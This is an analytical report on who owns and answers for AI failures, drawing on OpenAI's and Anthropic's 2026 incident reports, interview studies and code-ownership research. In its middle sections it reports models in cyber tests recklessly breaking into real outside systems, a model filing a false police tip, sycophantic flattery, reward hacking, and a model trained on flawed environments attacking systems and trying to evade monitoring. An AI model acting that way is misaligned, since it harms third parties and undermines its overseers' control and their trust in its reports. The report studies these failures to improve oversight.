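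Whoever decided to launch knew the testers were uneasy and could have stopped the launch, so this part of the failure was a wrong choice by someone with authority. OpenAI does not identify that person or role and attributes the decision only to "we".

The case partly supports both expectations about small steps. OpenAI tried the model on a small group first but missed the fault because it measured the wrong thing. After the full release, it saw within two days of monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

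### OpenAI's new gate

OpenAI responded by committing to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as possible reasons to block one. Before this, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop releases. Under the new process, OpenAI can block a launch based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the process and planned an earlier trial with volunteers in some cases.

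OpenAI's published version of the gate does not identify who gives the approval. In a RACI matrix, the gate would be a new row with the Accountable cell left blank. OpenAI may well have named an approver internally, but outsiders cannot check whether that person is independent of the people who want the launch.

If some tester dislikes almost every update, a rule that always defers to testers' impressions would block nearly every launch. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. As with the O-rings, hindsight may make the unease about this update look more significant than it was.

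OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A company that sorts changes into tiers by expected impact would probably have put this one in a low tier. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a sensible warning but hard to reconcile with sorting changes into tiers.

The system had also grown in a way that no launch review covered. By 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. Users made this expansion themselves, so nobody had approved it. A review triggered only by the company's own changes will miss this kind of growth, so someone also needs to monitor what people use the system for.

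### Anthropic's tests with an outside partner

Anthropic's 2026 incidents began in its safety testing. The company tests each model's hacking ability before release, using exercises in simulated computer networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that these tests began in February 2025 with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges. The company added benchmarks as they appeared and as its models improved, and outside partners built some of the tests and helped run them.

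In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. A run is a single attempt at an exercise, so this figure is not directly comparable to the 40 challenges, but the programme had clearly grown much larger and involved more organisations. In six of the runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environments, and neither company knew. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying model could do. Turning the safeguards off is reasonable if the environment is sealed,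 so somebody needed to check that it was.

Anthropic does not explain what each side had misunderstood. The error resembles the mismatch Snook described between military units operating over Iraq. It also supports Iyer's proposal to assign owners to the boundaries between components. Even if Anthropic had a good owner for its instructions and Irregular had a good owner for its machines, nobody would have been responsible for the mismatch between the two.

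Anthropic had the authority to stop its cyber evaluations but did not know that the connection was open. It began its review on 23 July only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident in its own testing two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began, after finding the first suspicious records, whereas Knight Capital's technicians tried to repair their software while it was still trading. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

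The company listed measures that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the tests as they ran. It said both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless postmortem, which looks for causes without punishing individuals.

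This promise avoids the usual argument over whose fault it was and gives one company the duty to fix everything, but it does not settle who should have checked the connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the account of the misunderstanding to Anthropic, so the press coverage is not a second source for it. Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

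### The security effort that missed the tests

These tests overlapped with a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defences, which its security team began directing in early April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features and set each team strict criteria to meet before returning to normal work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

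This effort had much of what the online shop lacked. A single team directed it across the whole company and could override other work, including research. Even so, Anthropic admits in the August report, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

A body with a broad duty and real authority can still miss part of the system. The effort covered computing clusters, internal accounts and product teams. Criteria set for each team can show when that team has finished, but not whether an activity was left off the list. A test environment built by another company and full of fictional targets would have been easy to omit. Anthropic conceded in July that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real.

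Monitoring could have supplied the missing knowledge. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards, and it does not give the sample's size. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06), and a 10 per cent sample about a 47 per cent chance. Checking the connection before the tests began would have been more reliable than either sample, because the fault was in the environment whether or not a model did any harm.

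The August report also sets out rules for partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the tests must run in an isolated environment with no internet access. Partners must examine the environment beforehand, state in every prompt what is off limits, and monitor the tests continuously. If a model crosses those limits, a person must be alerted and the run ended. Anthropic resumed outside testing on these terms and said it was following them internally too.

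These rules fill most of the gap because they require someone to verify the isolation before every evaluation instead of assuming it. The wording implies that the partner does this, but it doesn't specify whether Anthropic must also confirm it. If both companies check, the experiments on shared monitoring suggest that each should see exactly what the other has done, so that neither checks less carefully.

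### A changed explanation

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it thought had been misled about where they were. It revised this on 9 September after a fuller analysis, concluding that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It added that it should not have used what a model said to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

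The change in diagnosis matters because it affects which team has to act. Whoever runs the test environments is responsible for fixing an operational failure, while the people who train the model are responsible for fixing a fault in its behaviour. If the July explanation had stood, the training team might have had little reason to do anything. Anthropic now thinks that both the environments and the models were at fault. It believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, but that the models should also behave properly when isolation fails.

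Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It missed a set of records that the company found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator that had agreed to investigate. Those records included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The fault had therefore existed for about six months before anyone noticed it, including all of the spring security effort up to that point. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner.

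Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, which its Claude model then examined more closely. The search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". This is much better evidence than the July review, although it depends on an AI model recognising misconduct by AI models. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, because the misbehaving model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real consequences.

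The company's checks before release did not reveal that the models might behave this badly, because it had never tested them on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company added such tests after the hazard had appeared, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy tests.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes milder cases from both tests and its own staff's everyday work. In some cases a model worked around a restriction, and in others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

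On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form as if it might have information. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never went to detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised the company for the delay.

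The test was supposed to use real web pages, so a misunderstanding about the internet does not explain this case. Somebody presumably approved letting a model act on pages chosen at random, and some of those will include forms that nobody should fill in for practice. Anthropic does not say who approved the test or what they considered. The people who ran the police site had no part in the decision and no way to know they were in a test.

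Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the hazard without requiring anyone to foresee every dangerous form it could take, but it makes the tests less realistic. It also reverses an expansion of scope, which none of the three companies reports doing very often.

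### A group of users missing from the risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed another gap. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing certain models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the recording of suspicious exchanges.

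An exemption that may have been reasonable for a company's own staff covered the roughly 50,000 people who had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without the means to detect a dangerous applicant. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and a sample of the others. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

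Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. The report was supposed to cover the company's risks as a whole, but it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its February rating of this risk from very low to low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist.

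As in the spring security effort, someone had the job of looking at the whole but had an incomplete list of what it contained. A company could reduce this problem by starting from records of everything that runs the model, such as billing or computing records, instead of a list of products that people remember. Those records would have included the contractors' traffic even if nobody thought of it as a deployment.

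### The training freeze

Anthropic's most direct attempt to hold owners responsible for their parts concerned its training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring is flawed, a model can learn to score highly without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic believes models that learn to do this may become more willing to misbehave elsewhere.

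By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its staff could vet them and filter out or fix the flaws. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. This is close to the overload that Romanchuk and Bondar described, and it is some of the best evidence that such overload occurs in practice.

Anthropic also found that a few training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because such training might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and then found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time", a pattern similar to the one Rasmussen described.

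In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The arrangement worked in stages:

1. Anthropic set a common specification that every environment and its scoring had to meet.
2. The people who owned each environment used the pause to test it and fix it.
3. A separate group, responsible for quality and monitoring, rebuilt the underlying software, and the company rebuilt its review process.
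4. Every fixed environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after they were repaired.

The environments had owners before the freeze, but more than a tenth still had problems, so ownership alone was not enough. The freeze gave the owners time to do the work and a reason to finish it, because an environment without a certificate could not be used. It also slowed production to a rate that people can check, the first of the choices Romanchuk and Bondar offered, but only for a month. If production then speeds up again and the number of reviewers stays the same, the backlog will return.

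Flawed training environments appear to be a real hazard. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments it knew were flawed. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tried to evade monitoring, while the same model before that training, and several public models, behaved much better. Every environment in the experiment was flawed, compared with perhaps a tenth in normal training, so the result does not show how much harm the usual share of flawed environments would do.

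The company also mentions a success, though only in passing. In February, staff noticed signs of reward hacking during the training of Mythos Preview. They had the authority to discard three days of training and did so, then changed the environments before resuming. Such cases rarely become incident reports, so the published record probably makes oversight look worse than it is.

### Reviewers who dismissed the warnings

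The freeze did not catch every flaw. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. The monitors also missed some flaws entirely.

The reviewer who dismissed the warnings had the information, the job of judging it and the power to remove the environment, so adding a row to a RACI matrix to assign responsibility would have changed nothing. But the reviewers may also have been short of time, since Anthropic describes a system under strain, and someone with too many flags to judge has a reason to hope that most are wrong.

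False alarms make this worse. If 90 of every 100 flags were mistaken, to use invented numbers, a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right nine times in ten but would let every flawed environment through. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects reviewers to work with environment owners to make the monitors more accurate. Improving accuracy is probably more important, because stricter criteria give the same reviewers more work unless false alarms also fall. The company does not report how many warnings reviewers dismissed or how many of those were correct, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers dismissed correct warnings occasionally or routinely.

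### Amazon's disputed outages

The Amazon case is harder to judge because the company and its critics disagree about what happened. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported several outages linked to changes engineers had made with AI assistance. It also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on such changes.

Amazon rejected most of this. It said that its retail division had discussed a few separate outages at a weekly meeting, as it routinely does. According to Amazon, only one outage involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. Amazon said an engineer had caused that outage by following inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims.

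The dispute is partly about what counts as an AI-assisted change. An engineer who acts on a chatbot's advice has made one, even if no AI wrote any of the code. But the two accounts do conflict on the number of incidents and on the rule. Amazon's statement does not include its internal reviews, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter, and the company has an interest in how people see the tools it builds and sells. A newspaper can also mistake a proposal, or one manager's instruction, for a company rule. The public evidence is not strong enough to treat the rule as established.

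Amazon says that the cause of the outage was unrelated to AI and that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. An old wiki page does little harm when its readers know it is old, but an AI tool that searches the wiki may present the page as current advice to someone who has never seen it. If that happened here, connecting the tool to the wiki made the accuracy of every page more important. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, but it does not say whether anyone was responsible for keeping the pages up to date.

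The other dispute is over a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The Financial Times had blamed AI, but Amazon called it user error, caused by a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). Amazon said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had asked about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

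That last point may be right, but it does not show who was responsible. A tool can do damage only if its permissions allow it, so both the person who used the tool and the person who set up the role may have contributed. Amazon does not say who configured the role or who was supposed to review it. The phrase "user error" draws attention to whoever was working at the time, which is also where participants in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues tended to put the blame.

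Afterwards, AWS added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This is compatible with Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule, because a peer reviewer can be a colleague of the same rank and the requirement covers access by anyone, with or without AI. The requirement concerns permissions, the part of the system that had failed. Judging whether extra approval of this kind reduces failures would take statistics, because a single small outage isn't enough evidence.

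### Who decides what appears

In several of these cases, the company published after outside pressure. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery themselves, Anthropic began its July review after OpenAI's disclosure, and Amazon was replying to a newspaper. Company reports therefore probably under-represent failures that outsiders could not notice and that no rival had drawn attention to. Anthropic's fourth incident would have gone unreported if the company had not been collecting records for METR.

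Anthropic also publishes more than it has to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because they revealed alarming information the company could have withheld. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

That assumption is difficult to test. Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the August report against internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have described the incident in general terms. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. In the October report, the company withheld the names of organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These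 are good reasons, but the omissions still leave readers with less information to test the assumption.

The accounts are least informative about roles. The congressional report on the 737 MAX traced the approval of MCAS to the chief project engineer. OpenAI's account of the launch and Anthropic's account of the open connection contain no comparable finding. Anthropic's report on the freeze comes closest, since it refers to environment owners, reviewers and monitoring teams, and it is also the easiest to learn from. A blameless review can still identify roles, because a company can name a role without naming the person who held it.

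A company's admissions against its own interest deserve more trust than its explanations of causes. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that its spring effort had missed a major activity, and OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that it had overruled its testers. But Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation within six weeks, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check which training changes produced the flattery.

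### No owner, or an owner who chose wrongly

The distinction is clear in some of these cases and uncertain in others.

| Case | Who had the knowledge | Who could have acted | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sycophancy test before the GPT-4o launch | Researchers on related risks | People running the launch process | No owner |
| Decision to launch GPT-4o | Whoever weighed the testers' unease | The same person or group | Wrong choice |
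| Open connection in the partner's tests | Nobody | Either company | No owner |
| Contractors without filters | Not stated | Anthropic | Probably no owner |
| Dismissed warnings about training environments | Reviewers, from the monitors | The same reviewers | Wrong choice, perhaps under overload |
| False tip to police | Not stated | Whoever approved the test | Unclear |
| AWS access role | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

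The two failures at OpenAI were connected. If someone had been responsible for measuring sycophancy, the testers might have had a number to support their vague unease, and the person deciding would have had to weigh one measurement against another. When no one is responsible for an early step in a process, a wrong decision later can be much easier to make.

Bad decisions need a different remedy from missing owners. Naming an approver for GPT-4o would not have helped if that person still trusted the A/B test more than the staff, so OpenAI's rule about what may block a launch matters more than who approves it. For the open connection, naming an owner mattered more, because nobody had assessed the risk.

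The clearest gaps at Anthropic were outside its ordinary product launches, in test environments and contractors' accounts. A partner's test range and a rating platform both give a powerful model to people or machines outside the company, but they are easy to regard as support work. Nobody announces a launch when such an activity doubles in size, so there may be no date by which anyone has to approve the growth. Someone responsible for the whole system would have to look for this growth and would need the authority to ask other teams and companies what they are running.

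## Interviews and surveys of people who build and run AI

Companies seldom state in incident reports which roles were involved in a decision, but researchers can ask the people in those roles where they think their responsibility ends. For *Many hands make many fingers to point*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy. The interviewees thought that accountability is hard to achieve because so many people design, develop, deploy and regulate an AI system. Slota and colleagues concluded that the people a system affects must be able to challenge it and get it adjusted. Eighteen of the 26 let the researchers thank them by name, so they were probably speaking as experts on a general problem, since people describing faults at their own workplaces would have had more reason to stay anonymous.

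### Engineers and the next person in the chain

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build software in modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. The interviewees tended to divide responsibility the same way. They readily accepted that AI could do harm, but thought preventing it was the job of someone else, usually in another team or company.

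One engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, because it was an open-source project, and he left the problem of biased translations to the client who would deploy the finished service. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that program managers stood between him and the users. Both positions are reasonable if the next person does the work. But the interview with the translation engineer can only show where he thought his responsibility ended, not whether any client tested for bias or whether anyone was harmed.

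As the number of users grew, it became harder to know who they were. One participant knew all the current clients of the framework he worked on, but expected to lose track of them if there were 10,000. The virtual-reality company's staff had met most of its customers in person, which the technical lead said "doesn't scale". A team can therefore lose track of how people use its system as the number of users grows, even if no one neglects a duty.

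Some participants had to fill in ethics assessments, a kind of sign-off gate. An engineer working on a body scanner felt he had no authority to answer questions about the wider product and business. Another participant had to describe data storage that only the IT department understood. A third had no time in his normal week for responsible AI, because nobody had asked him to work on it. A company that sends the form to one engineer may therefore get answers from someone who lacks the knowledge or authority to give them.

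A few people acted anyway. One engineer watched a client's videos and realised that a request for "object tracking" meant monitoring garment workers through 15-hour days. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. This stopped the project but left no record of a refusal that another team could learn from.

Developers were passing responsibility to others before AI agents. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers who wanted to prevent harm still placed the main responsibility on users. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2020), most of the six engineers interviewed did not feel responsible for privacy, but 63 per cent of those in a larger survey did. Managers felt more responsible than other engineers. The difference between the interviews and the survey is a good reason not to judge how common a view is from a few interviews.

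### Models that do not come apart

Responsibility can be assigned module by module only if someone can trace a failure to the right module. This is difficult with AI models, according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), which compares the contributions in a finished model to a blended soup. Suppose a bank adapts another company's model for lending, and the result refuses 6 per cent of good applicants. The original model might have been biased, or the bank might have adapted a fair model badly. Mathematically, different sets of contributions can produce the same final behaviour, so nobody can identify the contributions from that behaviour alone. The bank could learn more by testing the original model separately, if the supplier still offers that version.

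*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses who in the chain could put a harm right, but does not draw on interviews. It distinguishes suppliers of infrastructure, data and models from intermediaries, companies that deal with users, and the users themselves. The possible responses are to stop the harm, correct it, compensate for it or prevent it. In the lending example, the bank could stop using the model and compensate the applicants, but it might need the supplier to correct a fault in the original model, in which case an owner inside the bank would answer for a fault that nobody there could fix.

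*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the supplier may also keep what it knows about the model confidential, or not realise that it has created a risk. The paper proposes sharing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the organisation using the system remains primarily responsible. This is fairer than holding the bank responsible for everything, but the parties would have to agree on what each contributed, which is difficult when their contributions are mixed together. One engineer interviewed for the study by Nguyen and colleagues imagined an AI developer blaming its supplier, as a manufacturer might, by saying "I am just using someone else's component."

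### Ethics staff without the power to act

Some companies assign ethical risk to specialists, but Rakova and colleagues, in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), found that companies often acted on it only under outside pressure. Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and numerical targets, and they took a personal risk when they raised a problem. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. The person listed as a system's owner may therefore know much less about it within months of being named.

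In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviewed the wider literature and listed "power to act" as one of four common barriers, along with modularity. Nguyen and colleagues found less about it in their 27 interviews. They marked only three passages about people who were formally responsible without authority, compared with 23 about responsibility spread within an organisation and 24 about responsibility spread between organisations. These numbers count passages rather than people, so they don't show how often each problem occurs.

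### Who agrees to talk

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers approached 37 people, many of them through existing connections, and had interviewed eight. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first to get approval to answer. The researchers thought people were wary because admitting knowledge of a risk can create liability. If so, interviews may miss some of the worst cases, although people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

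Even candid people can misjudge their own behaviour, as the students in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment did. It is still useful to ask people where their job ends, because they are unlikely to check for a hazard they think is someone else's responsibility.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Engineers can often pass responsibility to someone else in the chain, but the employee facing the customer has nobody to pass it to. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who had used a decision-support system regularly for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings, a group that included restaurant crew as well as managers. The researchers visited them at work and watched them use the systems, which ranged from simple rules to machine learning.

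| Role of the AI | Main use | Who decides | Who has to explain | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Medical diagnosis | The clinician | The clinician | Warnings about when the tool is unreliable |
| Arbiter | Loan approval | The AI system | The bank employee | Reasons to give customers, and a way to record exceptions |
| Manager | Scheduling, hiring, marketing | The AI system, by default | Anyone who departs from its output | Ways to inspect and challenge its patterns |

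Lee and colleagues call the bank employees "explainers-of-record". One told the researchers that customers were "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Another had seen two applicants in very similar situations get opposite answers and could only apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed the context, but it gave them few ways to add it.

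In the third group, workers could sometimes overrule the system, but felt they had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A right to overrule the system is less useful if people have to explain their decisions only when they depart from its recommendations.

According to Lee and colleagues, the companies often introduced AI to improve productivity or coordination, and the workers' new roles emerged only afterwards. Bank staff may therefore have ended up answering for decisions they could not change without anyone planning it. But they had to explain head office's refusals long before AI, so the system may not be the whole cause. Each role also appeared mostly in one kind of workplace, so it is hard to separate the effect of the AI's role from the customs of medicine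 or banking.

*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a field study lasting several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. The study also found that companies expect staff to defend AI decisions they did not make and often do not fully understand. Choroszewicz studied public-sector staff testing generative AI tools and found that their accountability did not match their control, so the mismatch can begin during a trial, before a wider rollout.

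### The expert panel

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) gives percentages that work out to 21 of the 29 respondents agreeing, five disagreeing and three neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talking as if agents decide makes it easier for firms and governments to escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will not necessarily fail.

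The vote shows what these experts think, but not how often such governance has failed. An expert could also have agreed simply because calling software a decision maker seemed like a mistake.

The article's recommendations included naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the system instead of the agent. These two could conflict. Romanchuk and Bondar's overload argument is a serious problem for the first, because a busy agent may make more decisions than its named human could understand. The second is more realistic because it allows a person to answer for the whole system and its limits. But it also extends responsibility to the developers and the company deploying the system, which is harder to document than the responsibility of one named employee.

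### Counting policies instead of owners

No university, official body or professional association appears to have surveyed organisations to ask them to name the person who is accountable for each AI system they run and can stop it. *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, a project description from the MIT research centre CISR, acknowledges that there is little evidence on how to divide decisions between AI agents and people.

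Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) report in *Sceptical by design* that 75 per cent of organisations have policies on using AI but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. The available figures do not measure who is responsible for a system as it grows. An organisation may have a policy without assigning an owner to a particular system, and may monitor its systems without giving anyone the authority to act on the results.

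BCG warns that companies often give a successful agent more autonomy or new capabilities, and that such upgrades "may not trigger a comprehensive review". This is the pattern of scope expansion that most needs measuring. But BCG is a consultancy that advises companies on AI, and its warning does not measure how often companies skip the review.

### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming an owner is that it may put the blame on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

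Suppose the bank makes a branch manager the owner of its lending system. The manager did not choose the model and cannot inspect it or switch it off. When the system wrongly refuses loans to hundreds of people, regulators and journalists find the manager's name on the form. The bank disciplines the manager and appoints another, while the executives who bought the system and the supplier that built it change nothing. The appointment may have made the failure more likely, because everyone else had stopped worrying about a risk that seemed to have an owner. SmarterArticles argues that a company can name one responsible person much more easily than it can make everyone involved share responsibility.

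Experiments suggest that the named person could feel less accountable for work done with an AI, while others blame them more for it. In BCG research reported by Fortune (2026), professionals who thought that an AI "employee" had written a document felt less accountable for it. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies blamed a human more when the human's partner was an AI.

The worker in a moral crumple zone can be partly to blame. Uber's operator in Tempe was watching television instead of the road. But Uber had removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, so blaming only her would have left those decisions unexamined.

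A worker can suffer without being blamed. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), an article on the website AIhub, describes people who continually correct an AI system's errors but have no authority to fix the causes. Their expertise keeps the system reliable, but the system gets the credit. Making such a worker the "owner" would formalise this unfair arrangement.

### Authority, information and time

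Defenders of ownership can accept all this and reply that the branch manager was never really an owner. London Business School's *Who's in charge?* describes meaningful oversight as giving people the time, authority and understanding to stop an AI system when necessary. For the bank, that would mean:

- **Authority.** The owner can suspend the system or refuse to extend it to new kinds of loan, without first persuading the sales director and without being punished for lost business.
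- **Information.** The owner hears about every change, including the supplier's, and sees complaints and test results from the whole system, not just one branch.
- **Time.** The owner has working hours set aside for the job and few enough systems to understand each one.

A branch manager is unlikely to meet these conditions, so the bank would have to appoint someone more senior. Lee and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment where the AI will sit in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output and what those people will need. Anandarajan, a researcher at Drexel University, argues that late human review may correct an outcome but rarely clarifies who is accountable.

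Detailed records of duties can also protect workers. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) propose mapping duties in statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Reviewers then look for duties that conflict, overlap or belong to nobody. Ryan and colleagues argue that gaps in responsibility still leave people in positions where they could be blamed unfairly, while an engineer or operator with a clear record can show that they did their part. They therefore reject another scholar's suggestion that such gaps can be good because they spare individuals unfair blame.

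The interviews modestly support the reply. The clinicians in Lee and colleagues' study made the final decision and were accountable for it, and they mostly asked for better ways to check the AI. The bank employees were accountable for decisions they did not control, and they wanted explanations and a way to record exceptions. The clinicians also have training and professional standing that bank employees lack, so this does not prove that authority made the difference. The safety lead's success in the sepsis experiment is more direct evidence, though the workers there were AI agents.

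Meeting all three conditions is expensive, and some information may be impossible to get. If the supplier will not disclose how it changed the model, the bank's owner cannot judge the change by reading about it. The owner can still test the new version or refuse to use it, but only if the bank has agreed in advance to bear the cost of refusing.

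## Statistical studies of software ownership and change approval

Interviews can show where people think their job ends, but not whether software fails more often when many people share the work on it. Software companies have better evidence because they keep their code in version control systems, shared archives that record who made each change and when. Researchers can compare these records with later bug reports across thousands of components, including those that never failed. Accident investigations and companies' incident reports lack that comparison with components that never failed.

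### Measuring ownership from a code history

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) uses two measures based on each programmer's share of the changes to a software component. The first is the largest share, which shows how far one person dominates the work. The second is the number of minor contributors, defined as people who made less than 5 per cent of the changes. For example, if a payments module has had 100 changes, of which Ana made 70, Ben made 20 and five other people made two each, the largest share is 70 per cent and there are five minor contributors.

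These measures describe who wrote the code but not who is accountable for it. Ana may have left the company, and the manager accountable for payments may never have written a line. The studies therefore test a stand-in for ownership, whether a few people wrote most of the code and so probably know it well.

Who counts as an owner also depends on how ownership is measured. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) compared two methods on 25 releases of open-source software. One counts each person's recent changes, and the other counts the lines each person was the last to edit. In the typical file of a project, the two lists of people overlapped by at most 40 per cent, and in most projects they did not overlap. Counting changes tracked defects better, but it found no owner for files that nobody had touched since the last release, which made up between 19 and 67 per cent of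 the files. It would have found no owner for Knight Capital's retired trading code.

### Windows Vista and Windows 7

Bird and colleagues found that Windows components with more minor contributors had more failures before and after release, and those with a higher top share had fewer. According to *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023), the link with minor contributors was strong even after Bird's team allowed for component size, complexity and the amount of code changed.

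Most Windows programmers were major contributors to at least one component, so a minor contributor was usually an experienced engineer making a small change to another team's code. A team that adds a tool to an assistant it did not build is in a similar position. Bird and colleagues recommended reviewing minor contributors' changes more carefully and discussing them with someone who knows the component well.

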